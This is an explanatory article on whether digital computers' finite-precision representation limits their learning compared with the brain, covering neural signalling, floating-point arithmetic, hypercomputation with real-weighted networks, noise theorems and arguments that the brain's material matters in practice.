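# Does digital representation limit what computers can learn compared with the brain?

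## What analog, digital, continuous and discrete mean in brains and computers

Digital computers store every number as a finite string of bits, each 0 or 1. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, work with voltages and chemical concentrations that appear to vary smoothly. Some scientists and philosophers think this difference limits what a computer can learn, and they often point to how little data a child needs to learn a language or recognise a new animal. Others think enough bits can substitute for any smooth signal.

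The dispute over whether the brain is more like a digital or an analog computer dates to the 1940s. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the brain as a digital system in 1943. According to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in the same year that it was more like an analog computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* still describes the choice between the two models as a recurring controversy.

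Some of the disagreement arises because people use "continuous", "discrete", "analog" and "digital" loosely. A quantity is continuous if it can take any value in a range, and discrete if it can take only separate values. Analog and digital instead describe how a system represents things. An analog system represents a quantity by the size of a physical quantity, while a digital system represents it by a string of digits. The philosopher Corey Maley draws the distinction this way in *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), using the example of two thermometers on a 29-degree day. One has a column of liquid 29 centimetres high, and the other displays the digits 2 and 9.

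### The argument and its two possible conclusions

Spelled out, the case against digital machines runs like this:

1. Neural signals are continuous.
2. A digital machine keeps only finitely many digits of any number.
3. The part that the machine discards matters for learning.
4. So digital machines are limited as learners in a way that brains are not.

"Limited" could mean that a brain can learn some things that no digital computer can, whatever its size and however much data it gets. It could also mean that a computer can learn the same things but needs more examples. The second meaning concerns sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

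Suppose two learners are sorting photographs of mushrooms into two species. One gets 95 in 100 right after seeing 20 labelled photographs, and the other needs 2,000 to do as well. The first is a hundred times as sample-efficient at that level of accuracy on this task. A learner that stays at 80 in 100 no matter how many photographs it sees has a limit on its accuracy, which is a different problem from needing more examples.

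The two conclusions need different versions of premise 3. The conclusion that a computer cannot learn some things requires the discarded digits to carry something that no finite number of digits could replace. The conclusion that a computer needs more examples requires only that rounding blur each example a little, so that the learner needs more of them to make up the loss. The quick-learning child is evidence only about the number of examples, and it is weak evidence that rounding is the cause, because a learner with better starting assumptions (a better prior, in statistical terms) would also need fewer examples, at any precision.

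### One signal through a neuron

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive input, and an axon, the fibre that carries its output to other cells. The junction where one neuron affects another is a synapse. At most synapses, the input arrives as molecules of a neurotransmitter, which bind to receptors on the receiving cell. This opens channels that let ions flow across the membrane, changing the voltage across it. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* (Rana, Babushkina and colleagues, 2025) puts these changes at between 1 and 50 millivolts, depending on the strength of the input. Physiologists call them graded potentials, and they are the clearest case of a continuous signal in the brain. Some raise the voltage and others lower it. The cell body adds them together across the dendrites and over short periods.

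If the total reaches a threshold, typically around −55 millivolts, sodium channels open and the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts 2 to 4 milliseconds. A stronger input does not make a taller spike, and an input below the threshold makes no spike, so this step is all-or-none. The axon regenerates the pulse along its length, which lets it travel far without fading. *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential*, a 2016 review, lists this among the advantages of what it calls digital signalling.

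Most neurons fire between 1 and 100 times a second, as Rana and colleagues report, and no clock restricts spikes to fixed slots. A train of identical pulses can therefore vary smoothly in its rate and in the gaps between pulses. Some neurons do not spike at all. In the retina, the light-sensitive cells and the next cells in line pass graded voltages to one another, and spikes begin only with the ganglion cells that send the signal on to the brain.

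When a spike reaches the end of the axon, it opens calcium channels, and the incoming calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitter. In the classical account, which *Fusion Pores as Regulators of Quantal Size and Cellular Physiology* traces to Bernard Katz, the transmitter is stored in packets that each empty completely or not at all. The receiving cell's response is therefore a random multiple of its response to one packet. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* explains that physiologists write the strength of a connection as N × p × q, where N is the number of release sites, p is the probability that a site releases its packet, and q is the response to a single packet. N is a whole number, while p and q can vary by degrees. Chemical concentrations also consist of countable molecules. The simulation in *A spatial model of autophosphorylation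 of CaMKII* assumes that a packet of median size holds 1,500 molecules of the transmitter glutamate. It also sets the initial probability of release at about 0.2, so the first spike usually releases nothing.

A neuron's signals can still vary continuously after the threshold, although textbooks long described only the dendrites as continuous and everything after the threshold as all-or-none. Zbili and Debanne (2019), in *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, review evidence that the height and width of a spike depend on the voltage just before it, and that these differences alter how strongly the synapse responds. Kaas, Nerlich and Hallermann (2023), in *What calcium channels remember*, describe a more surprising case. Federico Trigo and Shin-ya Kawaguchi imposed recorded spikes on the axon endings of rat neurons, so that every spike had exactly the same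 shape. A weak, brief positive voltage beforehand still increased both the calcium inflow and the release of transmitter. When the experimenters interrupted that voltage for a few milliseconds before the spike, the effect disappeared. Most of the recordings came from immature neurons, so it is not clear how widely this holds in adult brains.

In the last step, which matters most for learning, the synapse changes strength. It tends to strengthen if the sending cell fires within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and to weaken if the order is reversed. Calcium in the receiving cell controls which change occurs, with a large rise leading to strengthening and a moderate rise to weakening.

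Most models assume that a synapse's strength can change by any small amount. Elliott (2024), in *Stability against fluctuations*, cites several experiments that suggest otherwise, in which single synapses seemed to have only a few possible strengths or to change in sudden jumps. Elliott reconciles the two by supposing that every jump has the same size and that spike timing sets only the probability of a jump. A gap of 10 milliseconds between the two spikes might then produce a full jump on one occasion and nothing on the next. Averaging over many synapses or many repetitions gives the smooth curve that experimenters usually plot. If that is right, the brain's stored "weights" are discrete, and premise 1 is false for them, which is the case where the argument most needs it to be true.

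### One number inside a computer

A computer writes numbers in binary, where each place is worth twice the one to its right. Nine is 1001, which means an eight, no four, no two and a one. A circuit might represent each 1 as five volts and each 0 as zero volts. Those voltages vary continuously, as a neuron's does. The circuit is digital because it is designed to treat any voltage near five volts as a 1, and a clock determines when it reads the voltage.

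Precision is how finely a system distinguishes values. With b bits it can distinguish 2^b of them, so 8 bits give 256 values and 32 bits about 4.3 billion. For fractions, computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation: some bits give the digits and others give the scale. One tenth makes a good example because it has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form. In the common 32-bit format, a computer stores it like this:

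```
0   01111011   10011001100110011001101
```

The first bit on the left is the sign, and 0 means positive. The next eight bits encode the exponent as 123. Subtracting the format's fixed offset of 127 gives −4, so the scale is 2^−4, or one sixteenth. The remaining 23 bits are the fraction, which together with an implicit leading 1 gives about 1.600000024. One sixteenth of that is about 0.1000000015, so the stored value is larger than one tenth by roughly 1.5 billionths. The nearest other numbers the format can represent are about 7 billionths away from the stored value. Extra bits would shrink the error but never remove it, which is the full claim of premise 2.

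### How an artificial network learns with rounded numbers

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the mathematical definition, the inputs, weights and outputs are real numbers with unlimited digits. The function is smooth except perhaps at a few kinks, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.

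Training depends on that property. The procedure measures how wrong the network's output is, works out the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

A simple network might have a single weight w and predict w × x. If the weight is 0.3, the input x is 2 and the right answer is 1, the network outputs 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. If the error is the square of the miss, its slope with respect to w is 2 × (−0.4) × 2 = −1.6. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.3 to 0.316, and the next output is 0.632, which is closer to 1. Training a large model repeats this adjustment for billions of weights at once, over enormous numbers of examples.

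This shows how premise 3 might come true. If the machine could store weights only in steps of 0.1, it would round 0.316 back to 0.3 and learn nothing from the example. With 32-bit numbers, it would store the updated weight almost exactly.

People who agree on the facts can describe the same system as digital or nondigital, depending on whether they mean its mathematical definition or the hardware that runs it. Piccinini, for example, writes that large language models encode information nondigitally, along continuous scales. That fits the models' mathematical definition, but the hardware stores each value as a string of bits.

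### Analog without continuity, and spikes that may be neither

Maley argues that "analog" should not be equated with "continuous," based on the analog computers engineers built for decades before digital ones displaced them. Most of these machines represented a variable by a voltage or the rotation of a disk, which usually varied smoothly. But Maley describes a common component, the step-function generator, whose rotating arm touched one wire after another. Its output might jump from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1, without passing through the voltages in between. The size of the voltage still represented the number, with 7.5 volts standing for 7.5, so the component was both analog and discrete. A clock with a ticking second hand and an hourglass filled with grains of sand are also both analog and discrete.

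In Maley's definition, a representation is analog if some physical amount goes up (or consistently goes down) as the represented quantity goes up, to within a certain resolution. To go from nine to ten, for example, an analog machine raises a voltage from nine volts to ten. A digital computer instead changes 1001 to 1010, so one voltage rises, another falls and two stay the same.

The philosopher John Haugeland called such stepwise devices digital because they are discrete. Maley replies that hybrid machines needed converters to pass values between their analog and digital parts, but a step-function generator could feed an ordinary analog circuit without one. Another objection is that each bit in a digital computer is itself a small analog representation, since five volts represents a larger number than zero volts. Maley accepts this but answers that the whole string of bits is still digital,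 because the value of a 1 depends on its place in the string.

By this standard much of the brain looks analog. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, gives the example of the noctuid moth, whose ear produces spikes at a higher rate as the sound of a hunting bat gets louder. At low rates the moth steers away, and at high rates it flies erratically to evade the bat. The firing rate represents loudness by its own magnitude, so it is analog whether it varies smoothly or in steps. This weakens the original argument somewhat, because an analog system with sixteen levels has only four bits of precision, fewer than any ordinary computer uses for a fraction. Premise 1 therefore requires evidence that neural signals are continuous, not just analog.

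Piccinini argues that spikes are neither digital nor analog. Piccinini defines a digit as a state of one of finitely many types that a system can reliably distinguish, with a definite place in a string. Spikes are all-or-none, as digits are, but they do not fall into fixed time intervals, and different neurons do not fire in the strict step that a digital code would need. The properties of spikes that matter are their rate and timing, which come in degrees. Spikes are not analog signals either, because Piccinini's definition of analog computation requires continuous signals, and a spike train consists of separate pulses. An abstract by Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar on The Brains Blog concludes that neural computation is "sui generis", a kind of its own.

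Piccinini and Maley disagree less than it seems. In The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini accepts Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition of analog computation. Both think the brain is, in general, not a digital computer. Neither classification establishes how many distinct values a spike train can convey.

Tee and Taylor (2020), in *Is Information in the Brain Represented in Continuous or Discrete Form?*, approach the question as communications engineers and use "analog" and "continuous" interchangeably. They grant that a neuron's voltage can take any value between about −70 and +40 millivolts, but a continuous signal can carry discrete information, as when the electrical signal in Morse code carries a message made only of dots and dashes. They argue that the brain's information must be discrete because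 noise, the random variation present in every electrical process, would turn any message with unlimited precision into a different message.

Tee and Taylor's supporting calculation contains a mistake. They take a signal with M possible amplitudes, let M grow to infinity while the spacing between amplitudes shrinks to zero, and conclude that the channel can carry no information. They get this result by setting to zero the product of a term that grows to infinity and one that shrinks to zero. If the signal's average power stays fixed, so does the product, and the channel keeps its capacity. This is why AM radio works with a continuous signal, and it doesn't depend on human hearing being discrete, as Tee and Taylor suppose. Their point about noise still holds. A receiver cannot reliably use differences much smaller than the noise, so a continuously varying voltage conveys only a limited number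 of bits in a given time, and physiologists can try to measure how many.

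## The view that continuous brains can do what no digital computer can

The best argument that a brain can do things no digital computer ever could is based on the fact that there are more real numbers than programs. A program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle write every possible program in a single endless list. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list, even an endless one, can include every real number (every value a continuous quantity might take). Most real numbers therefore have digits that no program can generate. If a synapse's strength can be any real number, and what the brain does depends on all the digits, a brain might compute something that no program can.

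Computer scientists call this hypercomputation, meaning the computation of a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, a device that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It can compute anything a digital computer can, but Turing proved that it cannot answer some well-defined questions. In the best-known example, the halting problem, no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

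The philosopher Paul Churchland made a version of the argument in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). Digital machines have access only to rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), and Churchland called this "a potentially severe limitation" on their abilities (quoted in Eliasmith, 2000, *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*). Eliasmith groups Churchland's argument with Carol Cleland's 1993 argument that Turing machines cannot compute many functions that physical systems realise.

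The square root of 2 is irrational, but a short program can produce as many of its digits as anyone wants. Mathematicians call such numbers computable, and a digital machine can use them to any accuracy a task requires. The limitation Churchland describes therefore has to come from the uncomputable numbers, not from irrational numbers in general.

Maurice Wilkes, who led the building of EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in August 1992 that digital computers cannot simulate the analog brain. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), the mathematician Ronald Cicurel and the neurobiologist Miguel Nicolelis go further, arguing that no Turing machine will ever simulate the brain's capacities. They treat spikes as the digital part of the brain's work and the electromagnetic fields that large groups of neurons generate as a continuous part, with each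 influencing the other. *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (Danaylov, 2015) introduces an interview that covers "non-computable [Gödelian] information" and 23 predictions that other scientists could use to refute the theory.

### An infinite answer table in one weight

These arguments leave open how a physical system would put the extra digits to use. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag worked out an answer for neural networks. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, study a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, so that activity can circulate for as long as the computation needs. The number of units and all the weights stay fixed. At each step, every unit updates its value like this:

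```
x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i )
```

Here the x's are the units' values, the u's are the inputs, and a, b and c are weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0, and turns anything above 1 into 1. Inputs and outputs are strings of bits, so only the inside of the network is continuous.

A single number between 0 and 1 can encode the correct answers to a yes-or-no question about every string of bits, such as "does the program with this code halt?" One can put the strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and write the answers in the same order, with the digit 4 for yes and 2 for no. This endless string of digits, with a point in front, is the number written in base 9. If the answers begin yes, no, yes, yes, yes, the number begins 0.42444 in base 9, which is about 0.4753 in decimal.

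Multiplying by nine produces the digits one at a time. Nine times 0.4753 is about 4.278. The whole part, 4, means yes, and the remainder, 0.278, encodes the rest of the table. Multiplying the remainder by nine gives 2.50, so the next answer is no. Multiplying the new remainder, 0.50, by nine gives 4.50, so the answer after that is yes.

Dropping the whole part is difficult because the result jumps (2.999 becomes 0.999, but 3.000 becomes 0), while the units respond without jumps. Siegelmann and Sontag use only even digits in base 9, which leaves gaps one ninth wide between the groups of values that can occur. All the jumps fall in or at the edge of those gaps, so a continuous function can give the right result for every value that can occur. Nine units compute σ(9x − j), for j from 0 to 8. When x is 0.4753, they give 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.278, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Another unit adds these with alternating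 signs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0.278, to get the remainder, 0.278. Doubling the sum of the values for j = 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives the digit, 4.

The actual proof stores circuits in the weight, which is more compact than storing a table. For each input length, the weight encodes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that gives the right answer for every string of that length, and a digit 8 marks where each circuit begins. Sixteen units count the 8s to find the circuit for the input's length and copy it out. Another part of the network, with fewer than 1,000 units, then runs the circuit on the input. Only one weight depends on the question, and all the others are rational.

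With rational weights, such a network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, found that about 1,000 units are enough for a universal machine, one that can run any program. With real weights, the network can answer every yes-or-no question about bit strings, including the halting problem, if its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input. The table shows why this can take so long. There are over a million 20-bit strings, and the network reads its weight digit by digit.

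If its running time is limited to a polynomial in the input's length (a fixed power of that length, for example), the real-weighted network can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. A Turing machine can solve these problems in polynomial time if it is given a hint that depends only on the input's length. Some of them are uncomputable without the hint. However, Siegelmann and Sontag think it unlikely that their networks could quickly solve the hardest search problems, called NP-hard.

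The loops are essential. A feedforward network has none and passes its input from layer to layer only once. *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) showed that rational weights can replace real ones in such networks if the depth is fixed, each unit's response consists of straight-line pieces, and the inputs and outputs are bits.

Even in a recurrent network, the number of bits of each weight that affect a computation is at most roughly proportional to the number of steps, T, because rounding errors grow by at most some fixed factor K at each step. To keep the final error too small to change the answer, each weight needs about T × log₂K bits, plus a few. If K is 16, each step adds four bits. A small network with this K, taking a thousand steps a second for 80 years, would take about 2.5 trillion steps. A digital computer could reproduce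 every answer the network gave in that time using about ten trillion bits for each weight, or a little over a terabyte.

So for a run of any fixed length, a digital network can match the real-valued one if it starts with the right bits. The real-valued network's advantage is that its weight contains the digits needed for every run length, which no program can supply if the weight is uncomputable.

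### What noise does to the digits

Gordon Novak, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, answered Wilkes in the December 1992 issue of the same journal. He pointed out that spikes make the brain partly digital, and objected that Wilkes had credited the brain with unlimited analog accuracy. Body temperature and blood nutrients vary over the day and affect how neurons work. People remain intelligent even when they lose neurons with age, get tired or drink alcohol. Novak thought it ludicrous to claim that a computer with six decimal digits of precision could not simulate components that are seldom stable to two digits.

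Novak gave no measurements to support the figure of two digits, and stability is different from precision. A slow temperature change that shifted many neurons together could preserve small differences between them. But it would ruin any scheme that needs a single weight to be accurate to hundreds of digits, as Siegelmann and Sontag's network does.

Faster, random noise is worse, because the network amplifies it. Suppose noise initially shifts the stored number by one millionth. Each reading multiplies the shift by nine, so after six readings it has grown to about 0.5. That is far wider than the gaps that keep the digits apart, so all later readings are meaningless. Reducing the noise a thousandfold would let the network read only about three more digits. Siegelmann and Sontag describe their networks as mildly robust, and a run of any given length can indeed tolerate a small enough error.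 But the tolerable error shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, and the noise in a physical device doesn't shrink with it.

The computer scientists Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that, for a very wide class of systems, no cleverer design can avoid this. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, published in full in 1998, proves that if a computational system with piecewise uniformly continuous noise recognises a set of input sequences with any reliability greater than zero, then that set is regular.

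In this theorem, a system's state consists of finitely many numbers within a bounded range, and it changes in separate steps. After each step, noise moves the state at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly over the possible states (except perhaps across a finite number of boundaries). "Recognises with reliability ρ" means answering correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ, where ρ is a fixed positive number. A set is regular if it can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a machine can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, but not whether a string of any length has as many 1s as 0s.

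The result holds however small the noise is, whatever real numbers the weights are, and however long the system runs. Maass and Orponen include networks of noisy spiking neurons as well as artificial ones. Roughly, the proof works because noise turns each exact state into a smooth probability distribution over possible states. Distributions that nearly coincide lead to nearly the same probability of each answer, so only finitely many differ enough to affect the result, and these act as the states of a finite automaton.

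The theorem puts a noisy brain in the same class as a laptop. A Turing machine has unlimited tape, but a laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so it too is a finite automaton, though one with an extremely large number of states. A brain could still have more usable states than any existing computer, but that would be a difference in size, which a bigger computer could remove.

*A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, by Maass and Sontag, shows that a recurrent network with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise cannot reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with 0. Such noise has a tiny chance of moving the network's state a long way, so at every step there is at least some chance, c, that it erases all trace of the past. Each step therefore multiplies the influence of early input by at most 1 − c. The theorem is compatible with people remembering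 things for decades, because if c were one in a trillion, a memory could last for about a trillion steps. A computer's memory chip has the same limit, since a large enough fluctuation will eventually flip a bit.

### Where a brain would get the digits

Even a noiseless brain would need a source for an uncomputable weight. A genome is a finite string and can specify only finitely many digits, and ordinary training cannot supply the rest. If the weights start out computable and each update is a computable function of finitely many examples, every later weight is computable too, because a program could carry out the same arithmetic to any accuracy.

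If a weight could take any real value in its range, one set at random would almost certainly be an uncomputable number. But its digits would be random and therefore useless as answers. The chance that 100 random yes-or-no answers are all correct is about one in 10³⁰.

The remaining possibility is that the digits arrive through the senses, but then the environment, rather than the brain, does the hypercomputing. The logician Martin Davis raised this objection to hypercomputation in general, pointing out that a machine that receives uncomputable inputs can trivially produce uncomputable outputs.

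There is also a problem with learning from examples, which the argument was meant to explain. Siegelmann and Sontag's network can hold any answer table if its one special weight is set to the right value. Suppose the network is given the correct answers for a million strings. One value of the weight fits all those answers and gives yes for the next string, but another fits them equally well and gives no, so the examples don't determine which value is right. However many examples it gets, the network still needs a prior that makes some tables more likely than others.

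Learning theorists measure this kind of flexibility by the VC-dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of networks can label in every possible way. The noiseless network has an infinite VC-dimension. Maass and Orponen proved that noise makes it finite for recurrent networks of sigmoidal units (units with a smooth S-shaped response) and of spiking neurons. Their bounds don't grow with computation time, but they are too large to predict how many examples a brain needs. The result still counts against using hypercomputation to explain how children learn so quickly, because unlimited digits enlarge the set of possible answers without giving the learner any reason to prefer the right one.

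### Waves that no program can compute

Another argument for uncomputable processes comes from physics. Physicists describe continuous change with differential equations, and the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found some whose data a program can compute but whose solutions it cannot. *The wave equation with computable initial data* (Pour-El and Richards, 1981) gives their best-known example, the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions, which has only one solution. The wave's height at the start is computable, meaning that a program can give it at any point to any accuracy, but its height one unit of time later is not.

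This can happen because waves in three dimensions can converge on a point from all sides, and the formula for the later height includes the initial wave's slope as well as its height. A function can be computable while its slope isn't. One such function assigns each possible program its own small region of the line. If the program halts after k steps, the region has a bump about 2^−k wide, with a steepness fixed in advance for that program. If the program never halts, the region is flat.

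The height is then easy to compute. To find it to an accuracy of about one part in 2^m, a computer can run the program for each relevant region for m steps and ignore any that haven't halted, because their bumps would be too low to matter. The slope can't be computed, because finding whether a region contains any steep part would reveal whether its program ever halts.

*The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data* (Pour-El and Zhong, 1997) extended the result to a wave that is uncomputable near every point of a region of space and time. These theorems are correct, and they show that a familiar equation can have an uncomputable solution even when the initial data are computable. Whether anyone could use one to build a machine depends on whether such a wave could physically exist and be prepared.

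In *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Weihrauch (2000) considers several ways to build a "wave computer". Preparing the initial wave exactly would mean fixing infinitely many properties, and measurement can guarantee only finitely many. Preparing a series of waves whose heights approach the right ones also fails, because waves of almost equal height can have very different slopes, so the results need not approach the right one. If the slopes also approach the right ones, the results do converge, but the builder would have to know the slopes, which no program can compute. The initial wave's bumps must also get narrower without limit, but sound in air, for example, stops being a smooth wave at the scale of molecules.

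Weihrauch and Ning Zhong also proved that a Turing machine can compute the later wave if it can obtain both the height and the slope of the initial wave to any accuracy. *Computable physics*, an entry in the online reference work nLab, reports their argument that this is the right notion of computability for physics, which removes the apparent violation. The difficulty of preparing the wave does not depend on the definition of computability, so it remains even though one might object that this definition was chosen to suit the answer.

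The original wave example also belongs to classical physics. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, notes that John Baez proved in 1983 that the quantum behaviour of any number of particles interacting through electrical forces is computable. Chemistry depends on such particles, so this result is more relevant to neurons than the wave example. However, a computable process may still take far too long to simulate.

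Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, study this problem for electrical circuits as well as waves, and ask whether a Turing machine could detect from the input data that the slope is uncomputable. Their work identifies limits on what general-purpose software can guarantee for every possible input, but it does not identify a circuit or brain that produces the answers a Turing machine cannot compute.

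### What a defender could still maintain

Siegelmann and Sontag concede that their work may be irrelevant to human thought, because people often take neurons to be low-precision devices. But they suggest that limited precision may constrain only observers and exchanges with the environment, while the system's internal values keep all their digits. Since their network's inputs and outputs are bits, outside observers would never need to read those values.

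Maass and Orponen's theorem leaves little room for that defence, because it concerns noise inside the system. A defender would need some quantity in the brain that affects behaviour and has no noise at all, which is unlikely in warm, wet tissue. Noise could itself produce behaviour that no program can produce alone, since no program can generate truly random digits by itself. But a computer can get such digits from a cheap physical device, and they don't solve the halting problem.

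A better technical reply for Cicurel and Nicolelis is that the theorem covers systems with finitely many variables, so it does not strictly apply to a continuous field, which has a value at every point of space. Still, noise would hide the field's finest details, leaving a finite number of features that neurons could use. Electromagnetic fields in empty space also obey the wave equation, whose solutions a Turing machine can compute from suitable data. To show that the brain can do what a Turing machine cannot, Cicurel and Nicolelis need an uncomputable process in the brain, and a field's continuity alone does not provide one.

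Physics may still contain such a process, and brains may use it, since no mathematical theorem settles what the laws of nature are. But behaviour alone could never establish this, because a program that stores a person's answers in a list can reproduce any finite record of them. The 23 predictions might support the idea that fields matter in the brain, but they couldn't show that the fields are uncomputable without a well-tested physical theory that implied it.

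## The view that the brain's material matters in practice

More people defend a weaker claim, that a digital machine might in principle do everything a brain does but that nobody could afford to build and run one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes the same distinction between principle and practice at the start of its report on the brain's computing power. It accepts that sufficiently powerful computers could perform any cognitive task the brain can, then asks how powerful they would have to be.

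In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues that the brain's material matters in practice because reproducing what the brain does in another material would take more resources than anyone could provide. Chirimuuta criticizes the idea, which John Haugeland named "medium independence" in 1985, that the same formal system can exist in any number of materials. Morse code, for example, works equally well with flashes of light, sounds or marks in a notebook, because only the difference between short and long matters. Chirimuuta objects that calling something possible "in principle" ignores the resources needed to build it. Microsoft Word is medium independent in Haugeland's sense, but nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run it.

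### Two conditions for practical independence

Chirimuuta calls what a system does practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the system's known capacities.

Living cells and silicon count as fundamentally different materials. Something can "feasibly" be done if the laws of nature allow it and people could plausibly supply the resources without relying on speculative technology. A system that fails either condition is practically medium dependent. For the brain, Chirimuuta considers only cognitive capacities, not functions such as maintaining the cell membrane.

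A description of every molecule in the brain and every interaction between them would be detailed enough to do what a brain does, but no computer could run it. An artificial neural network runs on ordinary chips, but Chirimuuta thinks it captures, at best, a rough outline of the brain's electrical signalling and none of its chemistry. The dispute is over whether some description in between is both detailed enough to do what a brain does and simple enough to run.

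Chirimuuta doubts that computers can in practice reproduce all the brain chemistry that matters to cognition, citing work by the philosopher Rosa Cao on how many molecular interactions are involved. Each neuron has many chemical sensors, and some of the interactions involve glia, cells that researchers often ignore because they don't fire spikes. Scientists simulate such chemistry, but the simulations need too much computing power to feasibly cover even the circuit behind a single cognitive task.

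### Why evolution would use whatever cells offer

Chirimuuta also gives a general reason to expect that no such description exists:

1. Signalling costs energy, and neurons are expensive to build and maintain. Large nervous systems still help animals survive, so evolution favoured brains that transmit a lot of information cheaply.
2. The cheapest way to do that is to use as many as possible of the physical properties that cells already have.
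3. A function can move to a very different material only if most of those properties make no difference to it.
4. A brain built that way would waste most of its capacity for signalling, which evolution could not afford.
5. So the brain is practically medium dependent.

Chirimuuta illustrates the second step with a person signalling with one arm. The arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and four bits if an observer can tell sixteen angles apart, though the observer will then make more mistakes. The four-bit code depends on how an arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. According to work by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin that Chirimuuta cites, local chemical reactions that use little energy do most of the brain's signalling, and neurons use spikes, which take more energy, for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. A computer leaves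 most of its material's properties unused and also spends energy to stop them interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages.

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not feasible on digital hardware, and that synthetic biology is the only feasible route to it. "Human-like" here means having the full, integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, in a machine that approximates the brain's own algorithms. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may have, or may come to have, an "alien" form of intelligence. A machine that learned as well as a brain by some other method would therefore not contradict the conclusion.

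The third step is the weakest. Chirimuuta uses analog computers to show how a device can save resources by exploiting its material, but also classes most analog computers as practically medium independent. A function can be easy to reproduce even when one device performs it by using a peculiarity of its material. The argument therefore works only if the brain exploits so many properties, interacting in such complicated ways, that no practical summary of them would be enough. Step 2 makes it likely that cells use many of their properties, but it doesn't establish how complicated the result is.

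Chirimuuta also doesn't estimate how much computing a chemically realistic circuit would take, and acknowledges that someone still needs to. Networks with billions of very simple units are already too expensive for all but the richest technology companies, and Chirimuuta infers that adding realistic biology at that scale would make them impossible to build. Without an estimate, no one can tell whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something no technology could overcome.

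Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, objects that the brain's material affects only how it computes. On this view, a computation is by definition a formal process, so it doesn't depend on whether neurons or silicon carry it out. Chirimuuta replies that engineers designed computers to carry out formal systems, but brains didn't evolve for that purpose. Neuroscientists simplify the brain when they leave molecules out of a model, and this doesn't show that the brain works independently of those molecules. Even if Drayson is right about the definition, it leaves open how the material affects the resources a computation needs.

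### Conrad on the price of being programmable

Chirimuuta's argument draws on Michael Conrad's 1989 comparison of brains and computers. As Chirimuuta presents it, Conrad traced the computer's inefficiency to the need to program it. Programmers can ignore a chip's physics only because its designers made that physics irrelevant to the program, which leaves most of what the material could do unused. Giving a new task to an analog machine that uses its physics more fully can require rebuilding part of the hardware. Nobody has to program a brain from outside, so brains could evolve to be efficient rather than programmable.

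Conrad also connected this to learning, since a brain changes its physical structure as it adapts. He thought a programmable machine could replace the brain only if this physical flexibility contributed nothing to the brain's ability to adapt, and he saw no good reason to expect that.

But an artificial network also changes what it does as it learns, because training rewrites the weights in the computer's memory. A program can also add units and connections if it has enough memory. Conrad's contrast therefore gives good reason to expect that a computer will need more resources to make the same change, but little reason to think that it can't.

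### What each extra bit costs

In *Analog Versus Digital*, the electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (1998) compared how efficiently analog and digital computing use resources and concluded that the most efficient design combines both. Sarpeshkar first applied for a patent on such a combination that year, and the patent, *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*, uses addition as its example.

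An engineer can add two numbers in an analog circuit by representing each as an electric current and joining the wires. The combined current is the sum. A digital circuit typically needs 224 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. But the analog current must be steady enough for a receiver to tell 256 levels apart, and achieving that precision takes a lot of resources.

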